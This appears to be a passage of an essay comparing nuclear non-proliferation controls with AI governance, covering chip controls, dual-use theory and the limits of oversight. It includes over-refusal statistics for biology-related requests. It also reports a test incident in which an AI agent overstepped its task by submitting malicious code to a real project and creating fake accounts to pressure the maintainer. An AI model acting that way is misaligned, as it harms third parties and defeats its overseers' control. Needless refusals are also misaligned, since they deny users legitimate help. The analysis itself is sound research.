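Companies have also held back whole models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners. Other software defenders had to wait until June for a comparable Anthropic model, which had its hacking abilities blocked.

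On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He called such delays costly but gave no figure. Separately, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

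Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors evidently did not expect the delays to damage the company much, although rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking were also circulating. The share price does not measure the harm to customers, who must keep using older models or buy from a competitor. That harm depends on how much better the new models are and how long the pause lasts, and nobody outside Anthropic knows either.

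Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it would forgo the benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants developers to slow down enough to make each step safe, which is a form of oversight.

### When rejection would pay

Rejecting a technology pays only if

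(fall in the yearly chance of catastrophe) × (harm of the catastrophe) > (yearly benefit forgone).

Miller's least favourable comparison implies that a nuclear energy programme adds 0.31 percentage points to a country's yearly chance of starting a weapons programme. This is a high estimate of the risk, because it attributes to nuclear power a gap that could be due to chance. If nuclear power would save a country about the size of Germany the 3,000 lives a year that Kharecha and Hansen's German estimate implies, then rejecting it saves lives overall only if each weapons programme leads, on average, to more than about 970,000 deaths (3,000 / 0.0031).

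Most nuclear weapons programmes kill nobody. If one in a hundred led to a nuclear war that killed 10 million people (both numbers are assumptions), the average would be 100,000 deaths per programme, and rejecting nuclear power would do more harm than good. If one in ten did, the average would be a million, and rejecting it would do slightly more good than harm. The historical record does not rule out the higher rate. None of the seventeen countries that sought a bomb between 1954 and 2009 has used one in war, but even if each programme had a one-in-ten chance of leading to nuclear war, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none of the seventeen did.

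Oversight changes the answer much more than a better estimate of the harm would. The table shows the expected number of lives lost per year under each policy, counting both the added risk of war and the lost benefit. It assumes that inspections and limits on enrichment and reprocessing remove 90 per cent of the added risk but also 5 per cent of the benefit, or 150 lives saved a year.

| Assumed average deaths per weapons programme | No controls | Oversight | Rejection |
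| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 31 | 153 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3,100 | 460 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 31,000 | 3,250 | 3,000 |

With these numbers, oversight is the best policy when the average is between about 54,000 and 9.2 million deaths. At a million deaths, rejection looks slightly better than no controls but much worse than oversight.

The result also depends on the size of the benefit. A country that could replace its reactors with wind and solar power might lose only 300 lives a year by doing so (another assumption). Oversight would then have to keep the average below about 920,000 deaths to be better than rejection, assuming it still reduced the benefit by 5 per cent. The 0.31 figure comes from decades when many countries already had inspections, so the risk without any controls could have been higher.

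Nobody can make this calculation for general-purpose AI as a whole, because there is no record of catastrophes or near-catastrophes from which to estimate a yearly probability, but it is possible for a single safeguard. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that, when asked to assess biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 declined 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76.4 per cent of the toxins and 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences.

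Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that both models behave with real users as they did in testing. In a million requests, Sonnet 5 would stop about six more dangerous ones than Opus 4.8 and refuse about 310,000 more harmless ones, which is about 48,000 for each extra dangerous request stopped. Those refusals could be justified if the dangerous request would help someone start a pandemic and that person had nowhere else to ask. They would not be justified for most toxins, and the models' toxin results are close enough that Sonnet 5's extra caution may not have stopped any more dangerous requests.

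## Where the nuclear and AI cases agree and where they differ

Adding oversight changed the break-even calculation for nuclear power more than a better estimate of the harm would have, so it matters whether oversight can work as well for AI. The table gives short answers for each case to the four questions in the opening section.

| Case | How much does it shorten the route to harm? | Can the dangerous part be left out? | Can outsiders see misuse in time? | Who could carry it out? |
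| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research reactor and reprocessing plant (India) | By perhaps five to ten years | Yes, since nuclear electricity needs neither | They saw the ability but missed the decision | A government |
| Power stations on imported fuel | Little, as far as the statistics can show | Mostly, since the plutonium stays in the used fuel | Usually, because inspectors can count the fuel | A government |
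| National enrichment plant (Iran) | Reactor fuel takes about three quarters of the work | Only by buying fuel abroad | Yes, until inspectors lose access | A government |
| Hacking ability | A lot, for finding flaws and now for exploiting them | Finding flaws, no; writing exploits, perhaps | Partly on the developer's computers, hardly at all after a download | Anyone with a capable model |
| Mathematical ability | It could supply the hardest step in breaking a code | Hardly, for public-key encryption | Seldom, since reading a copied message leaves no trace | Anyone who has the method |
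| Biological weapons knowledge | A lot in computer exercises, unclear in the laboratory | Many facts, yes; reasoning, no | Partly, from requests to the model and orders for materials | A small group with laboratory skills |

Nuclear power and AI each have some risky elements that can be left out and others that are hard to leave out. Countries can do without reprocessing, and developers can leave out many biological facts, but enrichment and number theory are hard to separate from their dangerous uses.

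The two technologies differ much more clearly in the last two columns. Only governments have built nuclear bombs, and inspectors with access can usually tell what a declared plant is doing. Many more people could misuse an AI model, and once they have downloaded one, nobody can watch what they do with it.

### Why some technologies are easier to control

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why governments have agreed to limit some military technologies and not others. Almost all of these technologies have civilian uses, so civilian use alone cannot explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe therefore ask two further questions about each technology.

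The first, which they call distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from the same production process, where their owners put them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a hall of centrifuges looks much the same whether its owner wants reactor fuel or weapons material.

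The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses, such as small drones, are highly integrated. Nuclear technology is less integrated because it is expensive and has few uses.

Low distinguishability creates a detection problem, because inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. Close inspection creates a disclosure problem when the technology is highly integrated, because it also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Governments can usually cope with one of these problems, but when a technology has both, they need inspections that are too intrusive to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

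| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships: countries could check limits from a distance |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: the dead zone |

They tested the theory on 24 technologies. The most persuasive evidence comes from two whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos and space rockets did not, and the two countries agreed to limits without inspectors. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons. Once spacecraft could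 dock with one another, the same manoeuvre could be used to repair a satellite or sabotage it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989. The same two rivals had reached agreement on missiles, although their relations also worsened during those years.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but that the technology is little integrated with the rest of a country's military. An inspector in an enrichment plant learns a lot about a country's ability to make a bomb and almost nothing about its tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe report that in 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but mentioned no wider military risk. Inspections could also have helped West Germany by convincing Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

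AI is not among the 24 technologies because the study counts only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Inspectors would have to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, which might reveal much about a country's other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe also class computer chips and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

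The theory fits the cases well, but the people who proposed it judged both the technologies and why talks failed. Only five technologies fall in the dead zone. One of them, biotechnology, has a treaty, though one without inspectors. Another is motor vehicles, which governments may not have wanted to limit.

The theory also concerns agreements between rival governments, where the disclosure problem is severe because a foreign inspector may be working for an enemy. A government that examines its own companies has less to fear, and Britain's AISI already tests American companies' models. So the theory gives good reason to doubt that countries will soon agree on an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but much weaker reason to doubt that a country can oversee its own developers.

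A technology's place in the table can change, as it did for missiles and satellites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Hickey's proposal to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart, so that countries could verify a future agreement. That might work for a narrow military system, but it is hard to see how it would work for a general-purpose model, which is useful largely because one set of weights can do many different tasks.

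### Material that inspectors can count

Nuclear safeguards rely on bookkeeping. For any period, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plutonium store starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 102 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is the IAEA's threshold for one bomb. Measurement errors can hide a loss of that size at a large reprocessing plant, as Lovins and colleagues warned. But this accounting method is sound because the same plutonium cannot be in two places at once.

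An inventory cannot reveal that someone has copied an AI model's weights, because the originals stay where they were. A computer's logs may record the copying, but a skilled thief may alter them. No one can undo the loss, either. Iran could still dilute its enriched uranium under an agreement, but Z.ai cannot recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded.

### Whether chips could take the place of uranium

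Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects made by a few companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating these chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that identified each chip and its buyer. Inspectors would visit data centres and install tamper-evident cameras. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was in the wrong country.

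The idea is attractive because a large training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide. Regulators have often used 10^26 arithmetic operations as the threshold for attention. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that, or about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). By this rough calculation, a 90-day run at the threshold would need about 32,000 chips, which would draw roughly 45 megawatts with cooling and other equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find undeclared data centres of that size.

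But the number of chips a company has does not show what it uses them for, since the same chips can train a model to design medicines or to attack networks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer complied with an agreement. This would ease the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, but both sides would have to trust the system, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative.

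The number of chips needed to train a model of a given quality also keeps falling, because better algorithms need less computing. Physics, by contrast, sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb. If the number of chips needed halved every year (an assumption), a model that took 32,000 chips to train would take 1,000 after five years. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, add that smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced chips to China, and that the dominance of a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan is temporary.

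The most serious limitation is that retraining a finished model takes few chips. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, and the filtering withstood retraining on up to 305 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the original amount. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent still needs about 2 per cent of the work of reaching weapons grade, and anyone who does that work must first have the uranium. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware, concede that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls.

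Counting large groups of chips is therefore useful for one purpose, identifying who can train a leading model from scratch. That could give a government months of warning and show it which company to question. It would not help against someone who retrains a downloaded model on a rented chip.

### Governments and small groups

A bomb programme needs reactors or centrifuges, a trained workforce and years of funding, and other governments can withhold some of these. A criminal who has already downloaded an AI model does not depend on a supplier who could refuse them in this way.

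Misuse by at least one user also becomes more likely as the number of users grows. If each of N parties independently has a chance p of misusing a technology in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To take invented figures, if 30 governments each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one misuses the technology is 26 per cent. With a million users it is 63 per cent, even if each user's chance is only one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower than each government's.

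Small groups have usually done less damage than governments. In 2026 criminals used AI to launch cyberattacks more often and more cheaply, but ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all the attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency saw. A nuclear war could kill millions of people. Biological weapons are the most worrying AI case because a small group might conceivably use them to kill that many people. Researchers still disagree about how much an AI model would help such a group.

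### Harm without a misuser

A reactor can melt down without anyone intending it, but only a person can divert its plutonium, and inspectors look for signs of that. By contrast, an AI agent working on a long task by itself can take harmful steps that its user never requested.

This happened at UK AISI in July 2026, when staff gave several models a hacking puzzle in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such cases in 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, or about one in five. That leaves one case in the 79 runs with other models.

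UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

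AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models. The one-in-five rate is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

It is harder to tell whether the model mistook real people for part of the puzzle. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded in its written reasoning that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A simple misunderstanding therefore cannot explain all of its behaviour. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

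Anthropic has described four other incidents that look more like ordinary accidents. In those tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly set up the system with a connection to the internet.

AISI's staff are about as trustworthy as users get, so tiered access would not have prevented the July incident. Monitoring and the maintainer's refusal limited the damage. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) quotes AISI as describing "a shift in the risk landscape", from people misusing models to agents exceeding their instructions. One incident is weak evidence of a general shift, but it shows that controls on users are not enough.

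### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

People who propose international controls on AI often take the IAEA as their model. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argued that the two technologies were too different. Horowitz and Kahn later gave three reasons: AI has far more uses, it has no scarce input comparable to enriched uranium, and its military value rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not.

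Their second reason is the strongest, as the limits of chip controls show. The third is less convincing when the comparison is with civilian nuclear power, because nuclear latency is also a matter of degree. Iran had no bomb in 2025, but each increase in enrichment had brought it closer, and other governments reacted to each step.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for particular industries, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This would not necessarily be gentler, since the FDA can keep a new drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective, whereas the IAEA cannot stop a country from building an enrichment plant.

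Hendrycks and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing to the size of the danger. They object that comparing AI to electricity or the printing press leaves out AI's implications for national security, and they prefer to compare it to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They may be right about the danger, but two technologies can be equally dangerous and still need different controls. Hendrycks and colleagues address that difference only in their argument about chips.

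Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, is more relaxed about the comparison. She finds it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because people can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, avoid plans that failed, and more easily discuss ambitious proposals like the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. That seems fair, although her method favours this conclusion. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case closely or making recommendations, so people who thought it useless were less likely to be included.

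In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) question a different assumption, that a developer can make a model safe by changing the model. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model is never given, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that defences belong mainly downstream, where attackers use what the model produces. For phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

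The argument works well for hacking, where owners and thieves make identical requests. It works less well for biology, where a developer can remove some dangerous facts without knowing who will ask for them, though retraining may restore them. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* makes the more modest claim that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. The July incident supports that view. Better network controls would have contained the agent, but in later simulations the model often attacked even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Narayanan and Kapoor had limited their argument mainly to misuse, though.

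In 2026 the same two researchers applied their argument to government policy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that limiting who has dangerous models is brittle because it depends on one barrier, which a cheaper training method could remove. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks. For instance, governments could pay for security testing in schools and hospitals, and companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences.

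Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws faster than people for years, and that making those tools freely available helped defenders. This is a good precedent, but Mythos Preview found flaws that such tools had missed for years. Their stronger point is that open models follow closed ones within months, so society needs downstream defences whether or not governments restrict models. Restrictions can still give defenders time to prepare, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge.

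### Electricity, chemistry and the missing premises

The fact that nobody can separate a technology's benefits from its dangers isn't enough to justify suspicion of the whole technology. Electricity is an example. The same power lines supply hospitals and weapons factories, and no company can generate electricity that only hospitals can use. Vaynman and Volpe class electricity as highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, the same combination they expect for AI. Yet countries have never seriously considered an agreement to limit electricity, because they would gain little from restraint.

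The argument needs further premises:

- The technology adds substantially to what people could do without it. If a terrorist can find the same instructions in a library, a model that repeats them adds little.
- The possible harm is large compared with the benefits. A small chance of a pandemic can matter more than a large number of minor frauds.
- Other defences would not prevent most of the harm. Email scanners and software updates make some dangerous abilities tolerable.
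- Restrictions would reduce the harm. They may not if another company or country will supply the same thing a few months later.

The first premise is enough to support the belief that a technology raises a risk. To justify oversight, someone would also have to show that the risk is serious and that particular controls would reduce it without excessive burdens. To justify rejection, they would have to show that even under the best available oversight, the expected harm would outweigh the technology's benefits. None of these steps follows from inseparability alone.

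Chemistry is a closer comparison than electricity because it has produced weapons of mass destruction. The industrial process that makes ammonia for fertiliser was also used to make explosives in the First World War, and many chemicals with peaceful uses can help make poison gas. In the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments banned the weapons without rejecting chemistry. The convention lists chemicals of particular concern and allows factory inspections, with limits to protect trade secrets. Governments can therefore control some of a field's products even when the field as a whole is inseparable from harm.

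AI developers cannot fully copy this arrangement, because a single general-purpose model can do both harmless and dangerous work. But developers and governments can still control some of what a person needs to act on the model's help, such as made-to-order DNA.

The difficulty of separating an ability from its harmful use also doesn't show how dangerous the ability is. Mathematics is the hardest of the three AI abilities to separate, but people can defend against many attacks on encryption by switching to another method, if a secure one exists. Some biological weapons knowledge is easier to remove, but its misuse could kill far more people. A developer may therefore have good reason to filter out facts about dangerous viruses but not number theory.
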